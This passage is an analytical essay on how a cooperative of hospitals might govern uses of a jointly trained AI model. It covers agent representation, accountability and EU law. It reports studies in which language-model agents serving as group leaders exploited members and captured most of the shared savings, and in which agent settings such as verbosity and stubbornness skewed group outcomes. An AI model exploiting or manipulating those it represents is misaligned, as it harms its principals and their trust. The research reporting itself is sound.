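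If the members have no rule on permitted uses, whoever can run the model decides. In the original form of traversal learning, the orchestrator sends the updated model back to every member, so A or C could serve the insurer without asking anyone. In Batbaatar and Yoon's version, the members hold only the lower layers and cannot run the whole model without the orchestrator. The steward that operates the orchestrator could refuse the insurer on B's behalf, or prevent A and C from serving a customer they had properly approved.

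## How faithfully AI agents represent the people behind them

A member can lose a vote even if its agent represents it perfectly. An agent that misrepresents a member may also cause it to lose a vote it could have won, or to win something it never wanted. Applying the standard of faithfulness that Jarrett and colleagues proposed would mean having the same members decide the same question twice, once in person and once through their agents.

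Five studies from 2026 are relevant to whether agents could meet it, but none had agents decide the permitted uses of a jointly trained model. Their agents divided budgets, wrote policy statements, ranked policies or answered survey questions, and many of the people they represented were simulated.

### How far an agent moves a group

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest tests, run at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. The tests began with 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, which work together with little human direction. A language model played 368 *personas*, invented people with written life stories. In each discussion, each of five agents interviewed one persona and then argued on its behalf, and another program redrafted the rules after every round.

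The agents seemed to represent their personas well. In 90% of cases, the policy written by a persona's own group included the rule that persona most wanted, compared with 69% for a policy from another group. But the drafting program ended every discussion at the earliest round allowed, because the agents already agreed. They had been instructed to act in good faith and aim for a positive outcome, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some actions, which few people would oppose. It is hard to tell from these results how agents would handle a conflict between a pacifist member and a defence customer.

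To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They completed 5,947 of these discussions. Their measure of influence was the similarity between the budget a persona wanted beforehand and the one the group ended up with:

$$S = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4} |p_i - g_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the percentage the persona wanted for priority $i$, and $g_i$ is the percentage in the final budget. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

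A high similarity score doesn't prove that the agent achieved anything, since the group might have chosen a similar budget without it. Anthis and colleagues checked for this in a second run of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models. On average, a persona's similarity score was 75.0 with its own group's budget and 68.8 with other groups' budgets on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion brought the result about 6.2 points closer to what the persona wanted.

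The experimenters also varied each agent's instructions, speaking position and language model at random. The Gemini run gives the size of each effect:

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Aiming for 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| A cooperativeness setting of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | 3.1 points |
| Arguing for the persona's exact percentages | 2.5 points |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | 2.1 points |
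| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

In the main experiment, which used models from five companies, the effects were in the same directions. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four kinds, and those running on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent relied on logical argument or emotional appeals made no measurable difference.

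The similarity measure works well for budgets, where getting close to one's preference is nearly as good as getting it exactly, but badly for prohibitions. Suppose A wants none of the shared model's time to go to military work, and the cooperative allots 5% to it. The similarity could be 95, even though A did not get the only thing it asked for.

The agents also had instructions not to accept or reject proposals on anyone's behalf, so the experiments did not test agents with a vote or veto. Because a language model supplied the personas' preferences, the results can show how an agent's instructions affect a discussion, but not how well an agent would understand a real hospital.

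### Satisfied principals

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people and analysed the answers of 746 participants. Each participant tried three ways of making a budget, in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

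People liked taking part directly best, rating it 7.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, but on the 1-to-10 scale the agents closed only a little over half the gap. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct participation could easily be due to chance.

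This is good evidence that people prefer a representative to a single AI that writes the policy alone, but much weaker evidence that the representatives were faithful. Participants generally thought their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but these ratings explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion". A member of a cooperative might feel the same even if their agent got every answer right.

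The outcomes of the three processes in the experiment aren't directly comparable because each person tried each process on a different topic. When people participated directly, they also argued with four AIs rather than other humans. Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare sending an agent with joining a discussion among humans, and opinion split about evenly.

A much smaller study found that people can be satisfied with agents that often disagree with them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to design agents to represent them on household energy. A language model first described each person from their survey answers. The person corrected the description, then compared their own answers to three scenarios with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the description was changed and the agent answered again. Later, the people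 and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 principals strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. On the new questions, however, how often an agent took the same side as its principal ranged from always to almost never. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its principal disagreed on this, the agent was in favour and the principal against. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents argued from general values and the benefits to the grid, while their principals worried about needing the car urgently.

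The participants had seen their agents improve on the practice scenarios, but nobody showed them the later results. Fell describes the process as a possible "overtrust engine". People who help to build an agent may want it to succeed, and may take general statements about themselves as personal insights. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

This explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't helped to design their agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. It also used only one language model. People's views on unfamiliar questions can change from week to week, so even a very good agent would sometimes have disagreed with the person it represented.

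B's directors could still easily make the same mistake by correcting their agent until it handles the health club and the hospital forecast properly, and then concluding that it understands them. They would learn more from testing it on requests that nobody used to write the profile, provided they write down their own answers before seeing the agent's.

### Agents that resemble one another

Fell also found that the agents were more alike than the people they represented. In the interviews, every agent supported cheaper energy for poorer households, though some of the people did not. In the later survey, agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did. Agents matched their principals best on questions where most people agreed, and those questions require the least knowledge of the individual principal. This is a problem for B, which wants an agent mainly because it holds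 an objection that the other members don't share.

Low and colleagues found a similar pattern on Habermolt, their public website for debates between AI representatives, which had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions at the time. An agent can interview the user about a topic before writing an opinion, or write one from its stored notes without consulting the user. To compare opinions, the researchers turned each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning the same direction.

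Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions that followed an interview. Their average similarity to others in the same debate was 0.745, compared with 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15.

Only 33 of the opinions followed an interview, and users chose whether to direct their agents in this way, so those who did may already have had more unusual views. Varied opinions can also be wrong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a longer profile will make B's agent more faithful, and asking B about each new kind of use may help more.

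Giving an agent basic facts about a person doesn't solve the problem either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built simulated Korean citizens and asked them questions from national surveys. Two simulated citizens with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second answers to a question about 46% of the time. Two real people matched in this way did so 4% to 8% of the time.

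Using different language models for different agents may make their choices less alike. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) assigned values such as security or simplicity to seven agents, which read a debate and chose among three policies. On child welfare, an average of about 5.6 agents chose the same policy when all seven used the same model, compared with about 4.5 when each used a different model. On housing, the average fell from about 4.5 to 3.4.

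Agents that disagree more don't necessarily represent people better. Three of the seven agents were assigned the same value, security, but behaved quite differently when run on different models, so some of the additional disagreement came from the models rather than the values. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the agents didn't represent real people who could say which choices they would have endorsed.

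### Whether agents change their minds as people do

The Korean researchers could also compare simulated discussions with a real public one. In 2017 a committee in South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The citizens answered a survey, studied information from both sides, and then met for three days.

Jang and colleagues built agents from 498 records of the first survey, giving each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the same question, read short summaries of the arguments and debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six language models. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

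| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Agents, lowest and highest model | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The panel's overall view barely changed during its discussions, but the agents' views changed by up to 18 percentage points. With each of the six models, a majority of agents ended up favoring a halt to construction. The models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction, but hiding the plant's name made little difference to the results.

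The agents also seemed to gain little from reading what the others wrote. When they never saw it, their final share was within nine points of the share after a debate, whichever model they used. In a separate test, each agent read an argument against its current position. With every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labeled as the agent's own, 81% to 93% changed sides.

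An agent like this could ignore a good argument from C and then reverse its position because someone had slipped a false entry into the record of its earlier statements. The cooperative would have to protect that record as carefully as the value profile.

Agents came closer to the panel's final view when the researchers told each one how its respondent had answered the first survey, mostly because the agents then stuck to the side they had been given. In other debates on Korean policy, repeating an agent's starting position in a single line also made it much less likely to change sides. A written rule against insurance scoring would therefore probably keep B's agent on B's side, but a description of B as a medium-sized hospital in the north might not.

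But an agent that keeps to its principal's original position leaves out whatever the principal would have learned by attending. People in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly, and by 13.9 when they sent an agent and read the discussion. Both figures probably include some random variation in people's answers. The difference is small, so principals who read the discussion may miss less than one would expect, though those who never read it would presumably miss more.

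The Shin-Kori comparison is a fair test of agents built from a few facts about people, but less so of agents that have interviewed their principals at length. The simulation lacked the real event's expert speakers and moderators. Because the committee never released individual answers from the later surveys, the researchers could compare only group totals, in which errors about individuals can cancel out. Still, a steward shouldn't guess a small clinic's profile from its size and location.

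### Turning opinions into a rule

Even when agents represent people's opinions faithfully, those opinions still have to be turned into a rule that a steward can apply. On Habermolt, agents can propose statements for the whole group, and every agent ranks all the proposals. The site selects a winner by the *Schulze method*, which compares the proposals in pairs and can choose one even when the results form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

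Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others on ten debates. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the users and how easily an official could act on it. Both judged the site's method the most representative, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. On that scale, 2 means a statement gives a direction without specifying who must do what. A single AI instructed to be specific wrote statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9.

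How much was lost in exchange for this gain depends heavily on the judge. Two judges compared the specific statement with a standard one for each agent. One judge preferred the specific statement in 26% of the clear cases, and the other judge preferred it in 87%. Neither judge was a user of the site.

However, a cooperative seems likely to face some trade-off. The agents of A, B and C could all endorse the statement "People should use the model responsibly", but the steward couldn't use it to decide whether to serve the insurer. A useful rule has to specify which uses it forbids, and the members disagree about which uses those should be.

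A cooperative should have its members read the final wording of a prohibition, because small changes can matter a great deal. "Never" and "not without consent", for example, permit very different things. Few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion, but some who complained about one wanted weaker claims. One changed "essential" to "supporting", and another wanted "always" to become "generally", with an exception for national security. In a third case, the agent accepted a user's point about history but kept the conclusion the user was trying to change, and the user gave up. There were only 15 complaints, about half of them after an email had pointed out risky statements, so they can't show how often agents misrepresent people.

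### Equal votes without an equal say

Suppose A, B and C each have one vote, and their agents discuss a rule before the members vote on it. A tells its agent to write long messages and concede nothing, while B asks its agent to be brief and friendly. If the effects in the Gemini experiment add up, the most extreme settings would give A an advantage of about 6.5 points, slightly more than the average persona gained from having an agent in the discussion. B still has its vote, but the proposal will probably be closer to what A wanted, and under majority rule B may not be able to reject it.

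Human meetings are unequal too, and some of that inequality is reasonable. Anthis and colleagues point out that a person with more detailed or stronger views may be justified in having a more talkative or assertive agent. If B knows more than the others about how insurers use medical scores, it makes sense for B's agent to say more on that subject. But this argument can't justify an advantage that an agent gets from speaking last or running on a particular company's model.

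If every member tells its agent to be long-winded and stubborn, the advantages may largely cancel out and leave a worse discussion. Members who don't know about these tricks would lose the most. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate the process.

The cooperative could limit message length, rotate the speaking order and give every member the same standard instructions. Anthis and colleagues suggest a budget for how often each agent may speak, though they haven't tested it. Requiring every agent to use the same language model would remove another source of unequal influence. But Sela's experiments suggest it could also make the agents agree when the members they represent do not.

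A better approach may be to run the discussion several times, swapping the models among the members' agents. If A's position wins only when A's agent has a particular model, the result depends on the software, and the members should discuss the question themselves.

It would be riskier to give more weight to agents that reason well. Sela had a more powerful model score how well each agent's reasoning reflected its assigned values, then multiplied the agent's votes by that score. In the housing discussions, this changed the winner in 19 of 35 cases. The agent assigned to care about performance averaged 0.95, while the one assigned to care about simplicity averaged 0.61. They ran on different models, so part of the difference may have come from the models' abilities. A cooperative using this scheme could take votes from a member because the member's agent explained that member's values badly.

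Members can limit all these effects by keeping their firmest objections out of the agents' discussion. If the agreement lets B itself, rather than its agent, veto insurance scoring, the insurer's access won't depend on how well the agent argues. The agents could still discuss prices, trial periods and safeguards, where a result slightly different from what B wanted would do less harm.

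## Who answers for a use that some members opposed

Suppose B has no veto, and the cooperative approves the insurer by 2 votes to 1 over B's recorded objection. B's agent was supposed to keep anything that helps insurance scoring out of B's training updates, but it had let through one update that does help. The steward gives the insurer access. A woman with a heavy cold then calls the insurer's hotline, the model scores her as probably depressed, and the insurer refuses to cover her.

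When she complains, A and C each say they cast only one vote. The steward says it carried out the members' decision. B says it voted against the insurer, and the company that supplied B's agent says B wrote the value profile. These answers may all be true, but she still has no cover and nobody to take up her complaint.

### Owing someone an explanation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, parliament, auditor or journalist, and it need not be the party that gave the actor its job.

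This definition excludes some of what organisations call accountability. Publishing documents isn't enough, because there may be no particular person or group who examines them, and neither is consulting people beforehand, because they can't then judge what the actor does. But the consequences can be mild. Bovens points out that many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone and are still very effective at getting people redress.

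The woman therefore needs someone who owes her an explanation, and a forum that can act if the explanation is bad. That person is hard to find because of what the political philosopher Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible.

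People usually blame either whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In the cooperative, the first would blame the steward for a customer it did not choose, and the second would blame B as much as A and C. He preferred to judge each person separately, on whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. A person can then offer an excuse by denying either one.

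### What each party owes

The insurer has to answer first because it refused the woman based on a score. But it could not have used this model without the cooperative.

A and C helped cause the refusal, because either could have kept the insurer out by voting no. In a cooperative of ten that had voted 9 to 1, a member of the majority could more plausibly say that their one vote made no difference. That shouldn't excuse them either, because members could then escape responsibility just by making their majority larger.

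A and C also cannot easily plead ignorance, because B had warned them that the model would classify healthy people as ill. They may still have a good defence if they tested the model on people with colds and found few errors, because their decision was then reasonable, though it turned out badly for one caller. They owe her that evidence and a correction. If they never looked into B's warning, their conduct is worse than if they had not been warned.

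The members chose the customer, but the steward decided how to check the insurer's account of the use, which records to keep and how quickly to act on complaints, and it has to answer for those choices. It may also have known more than the members did. If its engineers had noticed that the model confuses colds with depression and didn't tell the members before the vote, A and C could pass much of the blame to the steward.

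The supplier of B's agent owes B an account of why the filter failed, and should warn any other customers who use the same agent. It owes the woman less because, as in the earlier example of a weak filter, C's data would probably have taught the model to score applicants anyway, a few steps later. The supplier could reasonably give her that explanation, but it would be a poor answer to B, which paid for the agent to keep its own data out of insurance.

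B voted against the insurer, so it doesn't have to answer for the majority's decision. A and C might object that B accepted majority voting when it joined, and so shares responsibility for whatever the majority decides. But B agreed only to abide by the results, just as people who lose an election agree to obey the winner's laws without having to defend them. B is still responsible for what it did after the vote. If it learned about the faulty scores in March and told nobody until June, it must answer for that delay.

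Delegating to an agent excuses B much less than dissent does. An agent has nothing to lose from a harsh judgement, and the actors in Bovens's definition are people and organisations. If members did not have to answer for their agents, they could avoid blame by automating whatever they did not want to defend. B's best defence is that it tested the agent on updates with known insurance content, and that such a test would not have caught this failure. If B never tested the agent, it is partly responsible for the failure.

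### Who pays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether blaming a group for harm that only some members directly caused is always unjust to the rest. A cooperative can partly avoid this problem by separating compensation from blame. It can pay the woman from common funds straight away and decide later which members bear the cost.

If she receives £9,000, each member loses £3,000. The members might agree instead that those who vote for a use pay for any harm it causes, in which case A and C would pay £4,500 each. But if B also kept its third of the insurer's fee, it would do best by voting against every profitable use that it expected to pass. A dissenter who wants protection from the costs should therefore give up the income too.

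Compensation still depends on somebody receiving the complaint. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine organisations that deploy AI agents together under agreed rules. They note that each organisation loses the power to control the whole system alone, and ask who is in a position to act on each risk. In the woman's case, the steward can suspend the insurer, the supplier can repair the agent, and the members can reverse their vote. She can't be expected to know which of them to approach, so the cooperative's agreement should name one party that must take her complaint and pass it on.

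### When the law picks a party that lost the vote

Data protection law gives people in her position some help. Under Article 26 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are *joint controllers*. They must agree openly on who meets which legal duty, but people can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says. Under Article 82, someone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for the damage. That controller can then recover the others' shares from them. A controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

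Whether B is a joint controller depends on which processing caused the harm. A, B and C decided together to train the model, so all three are probably joint controllers of any personal data they used for that. The insurer decided to score its callers, so it is probably the sole controller of the scoring if the steward only runs the model on the insurer's instructions. This could change if the cooperative keeps the callers' recordings to improve the model, because it would then be using them for its own purpose.

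The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Fashion ID* (2019). A clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The court held that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. B could use this reasoning to argue that it isn't responsible for the scoring.

Article 26 contains no rule about members who lose a vote. If the cooperative kept the recordings, B could argue that it never chose a purpose it had voted against. A and C could reply that B had agreed to the procedure for choosing purposes. A court would probably give more weight to what B did than to the minutes, so B's position would be much weaker if it had continued training with the recordings after objecting to them.

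The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model. The provider is roughly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the voice model, because it does one narrow job. They would usually apply to a language model if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is typical for a model with about a billion weights.

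Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if different organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. Depending on the case, it may instead be the consortium itself. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

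Suppose B coordinates the consortium for a general language model, and A and C vote to offer the model to insurers, outvoting B. B is probably still the provider, because the definition depends on who develops and supplies the model. According to the European Commission, a provider must give companies that build on its model a description of its intended tasks and its acceptable use policy, so B would have to write out the permission it voted against. B would also have to publish a summary of the training data, including data that only A and C have seen. From August 2026, under the Commission's timetable, it could face fines for failing to do so.

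B can't easily pass these duties on to the insurer. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of the new version only if modifying it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting a model to insurance calls would normally take far less. B also couldn't rely on the open-source exemption if the cooperative charges for access, because *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists paid hosting among the signs that a provider is making money from the model.

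These rules do not settle who must compensate the woman, because the guidelines do not cover other EU laws, including those on liability. The rules do give members a good reason to choose the coordinator carefully. The agreement could let a coordinator resign before the cooperative releases a model for a use it opposes, and could require the other members to supply the information it needs and pay any fines their failures cause. Without such terms, a member that volunteers to coordinate may have to answer to a regulator for a decision it opposed.

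### Making sure that someone could have prevented the harm

Members can also arrange their decisions so that nobody can truthfully claim to have been powerless. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) count a participant as responsible for a harm if, at some point during the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A procedure has *peer k-oversight* if at least $k$ participants are responsible whenever harm occurs.

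In one example, six factories take turns dumping a load of waste. Each can reach two of three lakes, and four loads in a lake kill its fish. If one AI agent directs all six factories, only that agent can be responsible. If one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, either can save all the fish by putting one load in each lake, so both are responsible if any fish die. With two agents, the fish survive even if one malfunctions, as long as the other spreads its loads this way.

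Mohsen and Naumov proved that if some division of the decisions makes at least $k$ agents responsible for every harm, then a division among only $k$ agents can do the same. They also gave an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Its running time is manageable relative to the number of possible situations, but somebody has to list those situations first, and six factories with two choices each already produce 64 possible endings.

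The definition works well for vetoes. If A, B and C must all sign before an insurer gets access, each could have refused, so all three are responsible for the result. The definition gives stranger results under majority voting. Suppose the members vote in turn on the insurer's access, with A and C in favour and B against, and that the approval counts as the harm.

| Order of voting | Who counts as responsible |
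|---|---|
| B, A, C | A and C |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | nobody |

When B votes first, A and C each know that their own no would defeat the proposal. When A votes first, it can't guarantee anything, because B and C might outvote it. When B votes last, C can't guarantee anything either, since B might have voted yes. A and C cast the same votes in every case, and it seems wrong that the order should decide whether they are to blame. (The result does suggest that a cooperative should let known objectors vote first, so that supporters can't hide behind a decision that someone else might have made.)

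Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge a similar problem with secret ballots. If three people all vote at the same time to kill a cat, none of them could have saved it alone. Under the definition, nobody is therefore responsible, although most people would blame all three. Under another definition, anyone who did not make their best effort to prevent the harm is to blame. This correctly makes all three voters responsible, but the definition only makes sense when everyone acts once and at the same time.

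Their definition also leaves out what a participant knew, what it would have had to give up to prevent the outcome, and whether it had any duty to step in. Perhaps A could have prevented the refusal by deleting the model, but that would have cut off every clinic. Being responsible in this sense doesn't oblige anyone to explain anything to the woman. An AI agent can count towards $k$, so a cooperative could satisfy the definition with two agents and no person who has to answer for them.

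The hardest part for a divided cooperative is deciding beforehand which outcomes are harmful. B would count insurance scoring as harmful, but A and C would not. The design is therefore most useful against outcomes that all the members want to prevent, such as a leak of patients' records, and can't settle a dispute over a use that some of them want.

### Leaving as a punishment

If B can't win the vote, it can threaten to leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies how well this threat works when members have no other way to punish whoever is in charge. In its theory, people may form groups, and each group lets one member, the *centre*, decide for the rest. The centre resembles a steward that is also a member and cares only about its own payoff.

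The $m$ members of a group, including the centre, split a fixed cost $\kappa$ equally each round. Each member except the centre also loses $\ell$ each round from giving up control. The centre can exploit a member by taking $d$ from it each round. Members can leave only at the end of a term of $L$ rounds, and an exploited member notices and leaves for good with probability $\alpha$. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability $\delta$.

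Two limits on the size of a group follow:

$$m \ge \frac{\kappa}{\kappa-\ell} \qquad\qquad m(m-1) \le \frac{\alpha\kappa\,\delta^L}{d\,(1-\delta^L)}$$

Suppose the cost is 100, split equally, and losing control is equivalent to a cost of 60. In a group of two, the member without control pays 50 and loses 60, a total of 110, which is worse than paying 100 alone. In a group of three, the total falls to about 93, so the smallest group worth joining has three members.

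The second limit is the largest group size at which a member's threat to leave restrains the centre. When a member leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from 33.3 to 50 percent in a group of three, but only from 14.3 to 16.7 percent in a group of seven. Losing a member therefore matters less to the centre as the group grows, while the gain from exploiting that member stays the same.

Suppose the centre gains 10 a round by exploiting a member, the chance that the member notices and leaves is 0.5, and the arrangement continues after each round with probability 0.9. The table compares the centre's expected gain from exploiting one member during a term with its expected loss if that member leaves.

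| Length of term | Group size | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | yes |
| One round | 8 | 10.0 | 8.0 | no |
| Five rounds | 3 | 41.0 | 49.2 | yes |
| Five rounds | 4 | 41.0 | 24.6 | no |

With one-round terms, the threat restrains the centre in groups of up to seven members. With five-round terms, it works only in groups of up to three, because the centre can exploit a member for longer before facing any punishment. Ten hospitals on one-round terms would have to split into two or three groups for every hospital to be in a group that is both worth joining and safe from exploitation. On five-round terms, only groups of exactly three would meet both conditions, so at least one hospital would be left out.

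Larger groups can still exist, and their members may prefer to stay even if the centre exploits them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues claim only that the fear of losing a single member won't keep the centre honest. An auditor, a court or members who leave together might still do so.

### Thirty agents that could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents that could found, join and leave groups. Every agent ran on GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. Five simulations began with all the agents in one group, and five with all of them independent. The costs and gains differed from those in the example, and exploited members always left at the end of the five-round term. For these settings, the theory gave a suitable group size of three to seven.

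The agents formed several groups, but the groups didn't last. At least two groups of a suitable size existed at once in 117 of the 200 terms. Some groups grew to as many as 14 members before breaking up. After the first term, centres exploited their members 52.9% of the time in simulations that began with one large group, and 42.2% of the time in those that began with independent agents.

Centres also took 91.9% of the total savings from sharing costs when the agents started out independent. When everyone started in one group, centres took 104.4%, so the other members were slightly worse off overall than if each had paid the full cost alone.

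The threat of leaving was weaker here than in the theory because centres could replace the members they lost. Each time an agent that had left chose a group, it also had a 50% chance of getting the option to rejoin. This is fairly realistic for an AI cooperative, since a steward that loses one hospital over an insurance contract may find another that doesn't mind it.

The researchers showed GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than Luna, the situations that Luna had faced. Both models usually volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5% of cases and Sol in 99.2%. But across 1,988 decisions as a centre, Sol started exploiting at least one more member 41.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In cases where only Sol did so, Luna's written explanations mostly concerned the higher costs it would face when members left, while Sol's emphasised that other members would replace them.

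These explanations may not show what caused the decisions, and Sol never experienced the results of its own decisions. When Luna did start exploiting members, it targeted a larger share of them than Sol did. The agents were instructed to maximise their own payoff, so the simulations can't show how an agent would behave if told to treat members fairly. They do give members a reason to ask which model the steward's agent uses, since willingness to take the job revealed very little about how either model would do it.

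### Leaving a model that is already trained

The threat of leaving works in the theory because a departing member stops paying its share of a continuing cost. Once the members have trained an AI model, they have already paid much of the cost. Suppose the group of three paid 100 a round during training but needs only 10 a round to run the finished model. With one-round terms, the centre can still gain 10 by exploiting a member, but its expected loss from doing so falls from 75 to 7.5, so the threat no longer works even in a group of three.

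B's earlier contributions also stay in the weights, unless the members built the model from parts they can remove. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu overview, providers of models released before August 2025 need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" data to comply with the AI Act if they can justify why this is infeasible. If B leaves, the steward may therefore keep nearly everything B supplied, while B loses access to the model. In the theory, a member that leaves can always go back to covering its own costs, but a hospital might have to train a new model from scratch.

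B's threat to leave can still put pressure on the others. A model that predicts illness needs recent records, so B's future data may be valuable, and B may be the only member that holds part of the weights. But the threat will usually be strongest before training ends, so B should bargain then for a veto or the right to take its module with it.

Even if a member leaves at a loss to itself, this may not help the people the use affects. The woman with the cold is not a member and can't leave. If B leaves, A and C can keep serving the insurer, and the cooperative will have lost the only member that objected.

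### Audit, published reasons, appeal and recall

Members who stay need other ways to hold the majority and the steward to account. Four are common, and they help different people at different times.

| Check | Who can start it | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | the members, before access begins | an explanation that others can test | nobody has to read it |
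| Audit | the members or an outside body | facts that the parties may not volunteer | the auditor may be unable to act on them |
| Appeal | a person the use has harmed | a judgement on that person's case | the person must know about the model |
| Recall | the members, the steward or a regulator | an end to the use | it comes after the harm |

Publishing reasons takes the least effort. A and C may have supported the insurer for different reasons, so each should give its own, and B should publish its dissent. B's warning that the model would score healthy people as ill is a prediction that somebody can check after three months. If it proves correct, A and C will find it hard to claim that nobody could have known. But publishing reasons does not by itself make anyone accountable in Bovens's sense, because nobody has to question the members or respond to their answers.

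An auditor can ask those questions. It could compare the steward's list of customers with the members' decisions, measure the model's errors on people with colds, and run B's agent again on stored updates to find out what it let through. B would probably never discover the agent's mistake otherwise. Auditors often can't enforce their findings, though. Bovens notes that public audit offices usually rely on parliament to put pressure on ministers. A cooperative could require a new vote whenever an auditor finds that a use has broken its conditions, and suspend the use if the members don't hold one within a month.

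The theory of leaving also gives a rough idea of how much audits can help. In the earlier example, an exploited member has a 0.5 chance of noticing and leaving. If a perfect audit raised that chance to 1, the largest group in which the threat of leaving works would grow from seven members to ten with one-round terms, but only from three to four with five-round terms. Members who are locked in for years may gain more protection from shorter terms than from better audits.

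An appeal lets the woman ask for a decision about her own case, while audits and published reasons mostly help the members. The panel that hears the appeal should not include A, C or the steward, because they would be reviewing their own conduct, as NHS England did with Foresight. The panel also needs the power to make the insurer reconsider an applicant without the score, which the cooperative can write into the insurer's contract. A single appeal may reveal little, but ten from people with colds would give the steward reason to check how the model scores anyone with a cold.

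Few people will appeal if they don't know that a model scored them. Someone who receives a slightly higher quote may assume that insurance is expensive, so the insurer should have to tell every applicant about the score and how to challenge it. European law gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions, but a cooperative can extend that right to decisions that an employee approves after glancing at the score.

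A recall stops the use for everyone. A steward that hosts the weights can recall the model itself, and regulators can order a recall. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Office was to gain the power to recall general-purpose models in August 2026. Such an order would presumably go to the provider, which may be a coordinator that opposed the use.

Members may also want to replace the steward. They can credibly threaten to do so only if someone else can run the model, so they should keep an encrypted copy of the weights with an outside custodian, who would release it to a new steward after an agreed vote. None of these measures restores the woman's insurance, so the recall order should also require the insurer to reopen every refusal in which it used the score.
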